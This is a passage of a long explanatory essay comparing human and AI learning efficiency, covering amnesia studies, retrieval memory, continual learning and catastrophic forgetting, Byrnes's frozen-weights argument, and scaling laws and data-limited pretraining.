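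Jon's memories were at least as durable as the others', though. Twelve weeks later, he remembered 33% of the facts from the second session and they remembered 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. His general knowledge before the study was slightly better than that of eight university students.

*Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly-Takacs and Moulin, 2025) reports a five-year study of another patient, CJ, who had become amnesic after treatment for brain tumours at age 11. At 15, he and his 11-year-old sister learned what 12 abbreviations stood for, such as HST for "high speed train". He needed much more repetition than she did. Five years later, he remembered nine of the 12 and she remembered three.

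CJ had far more practice, because the researchers stopped practising an abbreviation in a session once the learner got it right. He could also have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere, and his damage wasn't confined to the hippocampus. The result therefore doesn't show that amnesia improves long-term memory. His answers about where he had learned the abbreviations are more revealing. He said he knew one from a television quiz and another from trips to the bank, and he hardly ever mentioned the researcher who had taught him.

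Episodic memory therefore seems to matter much more for marginal learning than for the total amount of data a person needs. Without it, someone may need several times as many repetitions to learn a new fact, or dozens of times as many in H.M.'s case. Children encounter common words and facts often enough to learn them anyway, but not today's homework instructions or the way to a friend's house. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* explains that these patients rely heavily on their families and teachers, and can't become as independent as other people their age.

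The condition is also a problem for a strict version of complementary learning systems theory. If the cortex could learn only by replaying events from the hippocampus, these children should have had great difficulty learning to speak. One possible answer is that daily life provides much of the mixing that replay otherwise would. A child hears "cup" at breakfast, among hundreds of other words, and hears it again the next day, so the cortex could learn it slowly without replay.

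Unrestricted learning is harder to test this way, because vocabulary tests don't measure whether someone can go back over old events and notice a pattern they had missed. If Brown is right, people with developmental amnesia should have trouble doing that, even when they know as many facts as anyone else.

### Programs that store episodes

In 2017 Alexander Pritzel and colleagues at DeepMind built a game-playing program called neural episodic control. For each possible action, it stored descriptions of past situations together with the score that had followed. To choose a move, it found the stored situations most like the present one and averaged their scores, giving the closest matches the most weight:

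Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, vᵢ is the score that followed stored situation i, and wᵢ is larger when situation i is more like s. A single lucky discovery could change the program's behaviour at once, whereas DQN had to adjust its weights gradually.

Early in training on Atari games, the program learned much faster than DQN and other programs of the time. By 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, one of those programs had overtaken it on average. This fits the idea that a fast store is most useful before a slow learner has had enough practice. But the program stored only how well each action had turned out, so it couldn't have used an episode for a new goal, as the person who remembered the shoe-repair shop did.

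Lampinen and colleagues tested that ability, starting from a known weakness of language models. A model that learned in training that Plato taught Aristotle may be unable to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", although it answers easily if the statement is in its input. They argue that training stores information in a form suited to the task it was learned for, while a model can use information in its input much more flexibly.

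In one experiment, small models were trained on invented facts about 1,000 things, using 20 relations and their opposites, such as "contains" and "is part of". The training data included 20,000 facts in one direction and all but 200 of them in reverse. The models could recall the forward versions of those 200 facts, and could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. But when they had to rely on memory, they got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

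The researchers then gave other models a simple episodic memory. Before each question, the system placed a relevant training document in the model's input, along with some irrelevant ones. These models got most of the missing reversals right. Models given only irrelevant documents improved little, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more text.

In another test, the models learned thousands of codes. They could recite the full definition of a code, but couldn't use parts of it that they had seen only in the definition. Retrieval again solved most of the problem. In a maze with 20 objects, a program practised finding 15 of them and repeatedly passed the other five. Retrieval helped the program when it later had to find one of those five, but it still did much worse than with the 15 it had practised finding.

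Besides storing the right event, the model had to learn how to use it. When the researchers removed training documents that showed a fact and its reversal together, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the missing reversals right, even though it had the relevant document.

The experiments show that episodic memory can make information useful for more than one purpose, but they don't measure how many training examples it saves. They also don't test whether the model can find the relevant document, which is one of the hardest parts, because the researchers chose it for the model. A developer could instead prepare for new questions during training, for example by writing out every fact in reverse, but that works only for uses the developer thinks of in advance.

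### How AI memory differs from human memory

Language models now often work with separate memory software. In a common design, the software cuts old conversations and documents into short passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a list q in the same way and compares it with each stored list d:

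similarity = q · d / (|q| |d|)

It then copies the most similar passages into the model's input.

Such a system can store events far more exactly than a person can. At two bytes a token, the 200 million tokens that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood would fill only 400 megabytes, so a phone could hold them all word for word. But some systems store summaries to save space in the model's input. They can have the same problem as the coffee drinker, because the model that writes the summary may leave out a detail that later matters. *MemMachine* (2026) describes a system that tries to preserve the original record instead, and acknowledges that current systems only approximate human memory.

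Finding the right event is harder than storing it. A note about a shoe-repair shop might not rank highly for the question "Where can I get a key cut?", especially if other notes mention lost keys. A capable model can solve this by first listing the kinds of shop that cut keys and then searching for those, but only if it starts a search. People often remember something without trying, as when someone daydreaming about a wedding suddenly realises why one relative avoids another. *RippleMem* (2026) proposes a similar kind of recall by association, in place of separate searches.

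People and memory software also tend to make different mistakes. People fill gaps with whatever seems likely. Many are sure, wrongly, that the Monopoly man wears a monocle, and Nagy and colleagues report that most people choose an altered version of such a familiar picture even when the original is shown beside it. Memory software can return an exact copy of the wrong event. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) points out that a system may correctly report that a user felt anxious without having found the right occasion, because the user may have been anxious many times. The software's language model can then add mistakes by filling gaps much as people do.

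Researchers are starting to test whether these systems help AI learn from experience. Earlier tests mostly measured how well models could find facts in long documents or past conversations. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) gives the memory system the records of an AI agent using websites, then tests whether the system can supply what a knowledgeable colleague would have learned from them.

Over shorter periods, better memory clearly helps. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep all its reasoning between moves. Stored notes can also make in-context learning last. A model that learned an unfamiliar notation from an example on Monday can use it on Friday if the software finds that example and puts it back in the input.

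But the model has to read that example again every time, and some physical skills are hard to describe in notes. A model with this kind of memory can also keep a record of every trip without any change to its weights, whereas Jon forgets most of his trips but gradually learns what usually happens on them.

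## Continual learning: can AI keep learning as people do?

Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills over a long time without losing old ones. Even Jon can do this to some extent, but a language model usually can't, because its developer freezes the weights before release.

Developers have commercial reasons to freeze a model, and also a technical one. If they keep training it on new material alone, it tends to lose some of what it learned before.

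### How new learning damages old learning

A network with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it predicts how sweet a food is, from 0 to 1, by adding one weight if the food is red and another if it is soft:

sweetness = w₁ × red + w₂ × soft

Both weights start at 0. The network first trains on strawberries, which are red, soft and sweet, so the right answer is 1. Each correction raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5. The network then trains on chillies, which are red, firm and not sweet, so the right answer is 0. Only w₁ affects this prediction, so training pushes w₁ down to 0. The network is now right about chillies but predicts 0.5 for strawberries, for which the right answer is still 1.

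Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would give the right answer for both foods, and the network learns these values if its training mixes examples of both. So one remedy is to keep mixing in old examples, as replay does in the brain. Another is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* gives the example of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017.

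Holding weights back makes it harder for the network to learn something new. Suppose the training program penalises any movement of w₁ away from 0.5 as heavily as an error about chillies. Then w₁ settles at 0.25, and the network predicts 0.25 for chillies and 0.75 for strawberries, so it is partly wrong about both. A stronger penalty would make the strawberry prediction more accurate but the chilli prediction less accurate. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity (the ability to change).

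A developer can avoid the trade-off by adding new weights for each task and leaving the old ones unchanged. But the network then keeps growing, and it needs a way to select which weights to use.

Networks can also lose plasticity when nothing restricts changes to their weights. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. The researchers largely prevented this by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units, a method called continual backpropagation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiment doesn't show that, because it measured how well the networks learned new tasks, not how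 well they remembered old ones.

### How people protect what they know

People seem to avoid much of this damage by keeping different situations apart. In *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, Pisupati and Niv (2022) give the example of a shopper who knows the way to the cookies until the shop moves them because of building work. A learner with a single set of expectations would overwrite the old route and have to relearn it when the work ended. A person is more likely to treat the building work as a separate context, learn a second route and keep the first.

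The shopper has to decide whether a situation is new. In one common model, a familiar context starts with a probability that depends on how often it has come up:

p(context k) = nₖ / (n + α)  and  p(new context) = α / (n + α)

Here n is the total number of past visits, nₖ is the number in context k, and α sets how readily the learner expects a new context. With α = 1 and 19 ordinary visits, the probability of a new context starts at 1 in 20. Suppose the shopper then sees a barrier across the aisle, which would happen on one ordinary visit in 1,000 but on half of visits in a new context. The odds become about 26 to 1 in favour of a new context.

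This protection can cause problems when the old knowledge is no longer useful. Someone who has learned that a dog is now harmless may become afraid again months later, because the original fear remained stored with its own context. Pisupati and Niv suggest that a similar process contributes to some kinds of anxiety and to relapse in addiction.

Existing knowledge can also make new learning faster. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats where to dig for food of different flavours. The rats could then learn two new flavours and their places in a single trial. Two days later, the rats still remembered the new places after the researchers had destroyed the hippocampus, so other parts of the brain must have stored the information unusually quickly. McClelland later showed that an artificial network can also learn new facts quickly, with little damage to old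 ones, if the new facts fit what it already knows. People may therefore not need a mechanism that networks lack, at least for learning facts of this kind.

People forget a lot when old material stops coming up. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could no longer tell Korean from other foreign languages, and brain scans showed no trace of it. But in a 2014 study by Lara Pierce and colleagues, children adopted from China as babies still processed Chinese tones much as Chinese speakers do. Even so, ordinary life probably helps people remember, because it mixes old material with new. AI developers have to do this mixing deliberately.

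### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model with frozen weights can't replace this kind of learning by reading more text. His example was a 15-year-old who becomes a leading expert in some field by the age of 35. The expert has gained new ways of thinking, each building on earlier ones, as well as new facts, so no set of notes would let the 15-year-old skip those 20 years.

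Byrnes starts with a program that learns by changing its weights, such as DQN learning to play the Atari game *Breakout*. A second network, built like a language model, learns to predict DQN's moves as DQN improves over a million updates. A programmer then freezes the second network's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects it to copy the levels of play in its training data, but not to keep improving for millions more moves, as DQN might.

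Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor described earlier, could keep improving because its hypotheses include every possible program, including DQN's learning algorithm. A real network can do only what its fixed weights allow. To play as DQN would after another million updates, it would have to reproduce the effect of those updates in its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do this is to run the updates, which means using DQN's learning algorithm itself rather than an imitation of it.

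He accepts that a frozen network can imitate a few updates, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. He also doesn't claim that the argument rules out language models becoming superintelligent.

One reader responded with a small network trained to imitate a rule for choosing between slot machines. Its training runs were 50 choices long, but it kept learning sensibly up to the 100th choice. So a frozen network can imitate a learning rule for longer than it did in training. But this rule only keeps a count and an average for each machine, while DQN adjusts more than a million weights.

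Other researchers have trained networks on records of a program learning, and reported that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that the networks may only have learned what the program discovered. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game may need only two, because they have seen the winning strategy. Byrnes suggests ending the records while the program is still playing badly, then checking whether the network learns to play better than the program did in those records. That would be a fair test, and it would take little compute with simple games.

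### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes also imagines training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, or anything that depends on it. Linear algebra is the study of matrices, grids of numbers that can represent operations such as rotating or stretching a shape. The model then gets several textbooks on the subject in its input. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

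This is difficult because the concepts depend on each other. An eigenvector, for example, is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, so a reader has to understand matrices first. A student's brain changes as she studies for weeks, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the books within the same limited number of layers each time it produces a token. Byrnes thinks notes the model wrote for itself wouldn't help, because it would have to understand those too.

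His critics replied that the model can spread its thinking over many tokens. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do up to 600,000 layers of processing in sequence. It could work out what a matrix does, write a clear explanation, and use that explanation when it reaches eigenvectors. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just another page of the textbook. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

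The model doesn't quite start again with each token, though. It stores some of the internal results it computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. One critic compared these results to updated weights, because both affect how the model handles later tokens. After reading a good explanation of matrices, the model could have a detailed internal representation of them available. But when it processes a token at layer 4, it can't use what it computed for an earlier token at layer 7. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only as written tokens. The cache therefore makes many concepts available at once, but helps less with a long chain in which each concept depends on the one before.

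Reinforcement learning could train a model to use its notes and cache better. A developer could reward the model for writing explanations that it later uses successfully, and for trying a different explanation when one fails. The critic who proposed this accepted that the method might be very inefficient. He also argued that AI already knows most of the concepts that AI researchers use, so it could automate their research without learning anything as new to it as linear algebra is to a beginner.

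These replies show that Byrnes hasn't proved his prediction, but not that a model could learn the subject. The recent mathematical proofs don't settle this either, since the models had trained on much related mathematics. In ARC-AGI-3, models worked out unfamiliar rules without changing their weights, but its designers built the games from a few basic ideas.

### A model from 1930

Nobody seems to have run the linear-algebra experiment, but a similar one exists. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Digital computers didn't exist yet, so the model should have learned nothing about programming.

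The researchers tested models of this kind on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions in its input and had 100 attempts at each problem. For comparison, the researchers gave the same test to modern models with the same design, which had trained on web pages that included code.

The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems, though they slowly improved with more training computation. All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the input included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

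Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is possible, but with 100 attempts, a model that copies an example and varies it slightly could also make this change by luck.

The experiment doesn't test the disagreement between Byrnes and his critics well, though he could point to the poor scores and they could point to the improvement with scale. According to the model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so it couldn't read a whole textbook chapter at once. It also got examples without an explanation of Python, and a person from 1930 would probably struggle with those too. The modern models had already seen code, so the comparison shows how much that exposure helps, not how quickly either kind of model learns something new.

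Software often misread scans of the old text. In a controlled test, models trained on the software's output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some later text also got into the training data and gave talkie a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations, but talkie probably didn't learn any Python from it.

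Later studies have used talkie for other purposes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well models predict text from before and after their training cutoff, and *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well they represent the past. Levine and colleagues planned to train a model comparable to GPT-3 next. They estimate that enough old text exists to train one that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A model of that size that accepted longer input could at least read the textbook.

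### Notes and long inputs

Many developers hope they won't need to update the weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes their reasoning. Pretraining uses data very inefficiently, but the developer pays for it only once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. The model's ability to learn within a conversation is what matters to users. If new employees need six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its input.

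At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of 40-hour weeks comes to about 2 million words, or nearly 3 million tokens. At the start of 2026, models could handle inputs of at most about 1 to 2 million tokens. The words from six months of work would therefore almost fit in one input, but a record of everything an employee sees and does would not.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes storing much less. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that always stay in its input, and longer documents that it can look up when needed. Suppose the model can take in a million tokens and needs half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then a better model may be available, which can shorten the notes and continue.

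According to the essay, current models aren't very good at writing these notes, because a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. The essay's proposal is to train the skill directly. A developer would give the notes to a new copy and score its work on later tasks, with a small penalty for long notes. Most of these tasks would be similar to the original one, but about a tenth would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes.

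Notes should work well for facts about a particular job, such as which language a client prefers. If Byrnes is right, they won't work for a new field with many connected concepts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AI may not need to copy human learning, just as engineers built aeroplanes without copying flapping wings. But those engineers could show that their aeroplanes flew, and no one has yet shown that an AI can rely on notes over years of work.

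### Turning a document into weights

Other researchers are trying to move information from a model's input into its weights. Many use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + αBA

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and A and B are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight rows in A and eight columns in B, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, or 256 times fewer.

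To teach a model a document this way, a developer can generate questions about it and have one copy of the model answer them with the document in its input. The developer then trains a second copy to give the same answers without the document. This works, but it takes a minute or more per document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to produce the correction directly. The network reads the document once and outputs A and B in less than a second.

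A small language model with these corrections scored 82.5% as well on a standard reading test as it did when given the passage. Charakorn and colleagues used 100 of the test's questions to compare the method with ordinary training on 100 generated questions per passage. Ordinary training took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65%, while the new method took about a tenth of a second and reached 87%. The new method could also store a number hidden in a document of 40,000 tokens, five times as long as the language model could read.

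Later papers have extended the method. *Internalizer* (2026) applies it to a model with 284 billion parameters. With a correction made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the correction. This measures how well the model remembers the text rather than what it can do with it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces the corrections for all the layers together, so that each can depend on the others. *vSFT* (2026) uses corrections to change an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments.

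These methods learn each additional document very efficiently, since the model sees it only once. But the network that produces the corrections first had to train on a huge number of other documents.

Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. The tests mostly measure whether a model can recall a document, not whether it can build one new idea on another for months. Each document also gets its own correction, so it's unclear what happens when thousands of corrections have to work together. The critics' best hope is probably a much larger correction that keeps accumulating, but that could bring back catastrophic forgetting.

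### Parts that change at different speeds

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Google researchers divided a network into parts that update at different rates. The fast parts respond to what the network has just read, while slower ones keep more stable patterns. This extends the idea of a fast store and a slow learner from two speeds to many.

The test model, Hope, predicted text more accurately than a standard language model of similar size. It also did well at finding a particular fact in a long document. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and these tests don't show whether a model can learn one skill after another for years.

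In *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 Transformer article, the continual-learning researcher Bing Liu said that the idea wasn't new and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Liu pointed out that people still had to choose and prepare the model's training data. A person at work has to notice what is worth learning, and nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins. Ali Behrouz, who led the Google research, also doubted that the method was enough.

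### Different changes need different updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on the same language model, which has 8 billion parameters. Some change its instructions, some change its weights, and others compress information for it to use. After each stage of training, the researchers tested the model on every stage. They measured forgetting as

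BWT = average of (final score on a task − score just after training on it)

over all the tasks except the last. If a model scores 70% on finance after training on it and 40% after moving on to biology, finance contributes −30 points.

| What changed | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | Rewritten instructions lost nearly all their gain in finance |
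| Facts in Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning learned some changes with little damage | Self-distillation damaged the model's memory of unchanged facts |
| Company reports and share prices, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | Reinforcement learning got worse on past and later years |
| An email program that the agent itself changed | A growing list of advice raised a larger model's success on three-step tasks from 32% to 47% | Success fell close to zero on ten-step tasks |

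Self-distillation trains the model on new material while keeping its predictions close to those of its previous version. This protected old skills when the subject changed, but it was a disadvantage when facts changed. In that case, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1.

Rewriting the instructions worked best for learning the changed facts, reaching a score of 0.24 by the end, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. So a system can forget even when its weights are frozen, because new instructions can replace or interfere with useful old ones. Keeping separate notes for each situation might prevent this, much as people keep contexts apart.

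The results give some support to the many-parts view, since no single method handled every kind of change. But the researchers compared all eight methods only on a fairly small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and used a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, only in the email test. A stronger model might write better instructions. Even if continual learning needs several update rules, that doesn't make it hard to formalise, since programmers have already written these eight methods as code.

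### Keeping a model able to learn

Developers may also be able to make later learning easier by changing how they pretrain a model. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

w ← w − γλw

γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the shrinking. Developers often set λ to 0.1. If γ is 0.001, the shrinking then removes 0.01% of each weight's value per step. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, a July 2026 post on the Kempner Institute's *Deeper Learning* blog, presents this research.

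The researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then trained them on tasks such as mathematics and medical questions. Values above 0.1 gave better results on these tasks. The best value tested was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one pretrained on 140.

In that longer training run, the standard value of 0.1 gave the best predictions of new text, but the model trained with 0.3 learned its next task better. So a developer who chooses a model only by how well it predicts text may choose one that is worse at learning. Changing a single number is the kind of simple improvement the few-mechanisms camp hopes for. But Han and colleagues mainly measured how well a model learned its next task, which doesn't show how much it forgot or whether it could keep learning through hundreds of tasks.

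### A prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed. Patel expected it to take longer than a few years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the solution might take another three to five important papers.

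By early December 2026, no leading developer appeared to have announced a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights during use without losing old abilities. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026) still identifies approaches that researchers have hardly explored. *Internalizer* (October 2026) describes its system as a basis for further work rather than a finished model. If a satisfying solution must let a model learn as a person does over years in a job, Douglas's prediction has not come true.

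Douglas's wording also allows an easier standard. Models have become much better at learning within a long task, and they can save notes for the next one. That may be satisfying enough for a company that wants an assistant to remember its procedures, but it wouldn't satisfy Byrnes, who wants a system that can develop a new field and build on it.

Developers might also choose not to release a model that could update its own weights. Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, points out that customers trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January that safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that had changed since testing.

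## Can larger models and more computation replace data?

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a person has 500,000 parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, was trained on about 20 tokens for every parameter.

Knoche thinks part of the human advantage comes from the different limits that animals and AI developers face. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text, and text is cheap. An animal's lifespan limits how much experience it can get, but it can grow more synapses if it eats enough to run them, and it can go over the same experience repeatedly in memory. On this account, developers could get closer to human efficiency by building much larger models and spending more computation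 on each example.

### What infinite size would buy

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much loss comes from limited size and limited data, while α and β set how quickly each part shrinks as N or D grows.

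The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer could therefore make the model 1% larger and use 1% less data at the same cost. The size term would fall by about α% and the data term would rise by about β%. At the best balance these changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, so the avoidable loss is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it needs D′ tokens to reach the same loss, then

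B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, making the model infinitely large reduces the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of about 7.

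The saving is small because limited size causes only about half of the avoidable loss in a well-balanced model. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds the saving to a factor of 10 and compares it with a human advantage of thousands to millions. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, and that making current models larger therefore won't make them as efficient as people.

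The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 3.7 for a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Such a network would typically give the right token a probability of 2%. The formula predicts about 13% for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

### Does the formula apply to a brain?

The original formula treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. They added one exponent, k, to connect them:

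L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The added exponent reduced errors in predicting the results of larger training runs, by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. The derivation of D/D′ still works, because two models with the same value inside the brackets have the same loss, but the fitted exponents change. On two large sets of training runs, making the model infinitely large reduces the data needed by a factor of about 7.7 for one set and 2.7 for the other, compared with 14 and 8 when the original formula is fitted to the same runs. The better formula therefore strengthens Patel's argument. On Hoffmann's data, the added exponent made little difference.

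Patel's figure depends on starting from a model with the best balance of size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 16 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. In the corrected formula, its size causes most of the avoidable loss, and an infinitely large model could match it with about 91 billion tokens, 175 times fewer. However, this calculation extends the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to.

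Knoche thinks self-driving cars are in this position. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. If driving follows a similar law, a network that small needs an enormous amount of data to make up for its size. Network size could therefore explain more of the gap in driving than in language.

The size explanation still fails if synapses aren't equivalent to parameters. Patel has already allowed the model to be infinitely large, so the formula would give the same limit even if each synapse were worth a million parameters. The difference between synapses and parameters matters only if the brain is so unlike these networks that the formula doesn't apply, which is close to what Patel concludes.

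There are better reasons to doubt that the formula describes people. It fitted worst in five training runs with fewer than about 0.4 tokens per parameter, which Besiroglu and colleagues left out. A person's ratio is far lower, at about 0.000002. The formula also describes performance at next-token prediction, which people do worse than language models. A brain-sized network could predict text poorly and still be good at something else. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data to be robust, but this doesn't show that the formula holds at ratios so far outside the usual range.

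Finally, Hoffmann's models were trained on each piece of text about once. A person can think about the same sentence many times, so a fairer test would let a model process each text repeatedly.

### Training on a child's supply of text

BabyLM, a contest that limits models to roughly the amount of language a child hears, is one such test. In its first round in 2023, the winning entries trained on at most 100 million words and did better than models trained on trillions. The tests mostly covered grammar and simple language understanding, and a model can learn which sentences are grammatical from far less text than it needs to learn chemistry. The apparent saving of more than 10,000 times may therefore not extend to other kinds of knowledge.

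In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to do better. The strongest learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Many entrants had tried arranging the text from easy to hard, but this helped little. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The rules now limit how often a model can reread its text, so the contest no longer measures what unlimited computation could do.

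Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens, the amount Patel assigns to a person, but set no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, models that had too many parameters or were trained on the same text too many times began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

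The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, the shrinking of weights described earlier. The best value for their largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Loss then kept falling as the models grew. The largest model did as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times as much data.

When they extrapolated from 1.4 billion parameters to infinite size, the saving rose by only about 10%, to 2.29. This is more direct evidence for Patel's argument than the Chinchilla formula, because these models had more parameters than training tokens, as a brain would.

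Combining models helped more. Kim and colleagues trained several models from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model may learn different patterns from the same text. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and the estimated limit for infinitely many infinitely large models was a factor of 5.17. A single small model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

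They also tried this on a model that had already completed general training. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it came from correcting poor settings. Using smaller batches and repeating the data raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8% with 4 billion tokens.

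*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce an ensemble with less computation. The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, in cycles of two passes through the data. A high learning rate at the start of each cycle pushes the model away from its previous solution. A low rate at the end lets it settle into a new one, and the program saves a copy. After the first few cycles, each new copy is also trained to match the predictions of the one before. Finally, the program calculates how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

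After 256 readings in total, this did as well as a standard open-source training method would with about 12 times as much text. Increasing the total to 960 readings took nearly four times as much computation but raised that figure only slightly, to 12.9 times. On questions about science and everyday objects, the figure was 16 times.

Using more computation can also take too long. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes several ways to learn more from repeated text, such as packing it together differently on each pass. But the best results can require so many weight updates that training becomes impractical, since the updates have to happen in order and extra chips help less with that kind of work.

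### Making more text from the same text

Developers can also use computation to produce new training material. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write new documents based on existing ones. The new documents often presented the same idea in a different form.

In the larger test, a model could train on a trillion tokens but had only 50 billion tokens of original text. The comparison model trained only on the original text, repeated 20 times.

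According to Knoche, the synthetic text gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Reading text four times is nearly as good as reading new text, so a model with five times as much original text could get almost the full benefit by reading it four times. The synthetic text gave only about 60% of that benefit, so it probably reduced the amount of original text needed by a factor of less than five, rather than 12 (60% of 20).

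Training on moving grid patterns before text, mentioned earlier, now looks less promising. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported that models trained this way first needed 1.3 to 1.6 times less ordinary text to reach a given loss.

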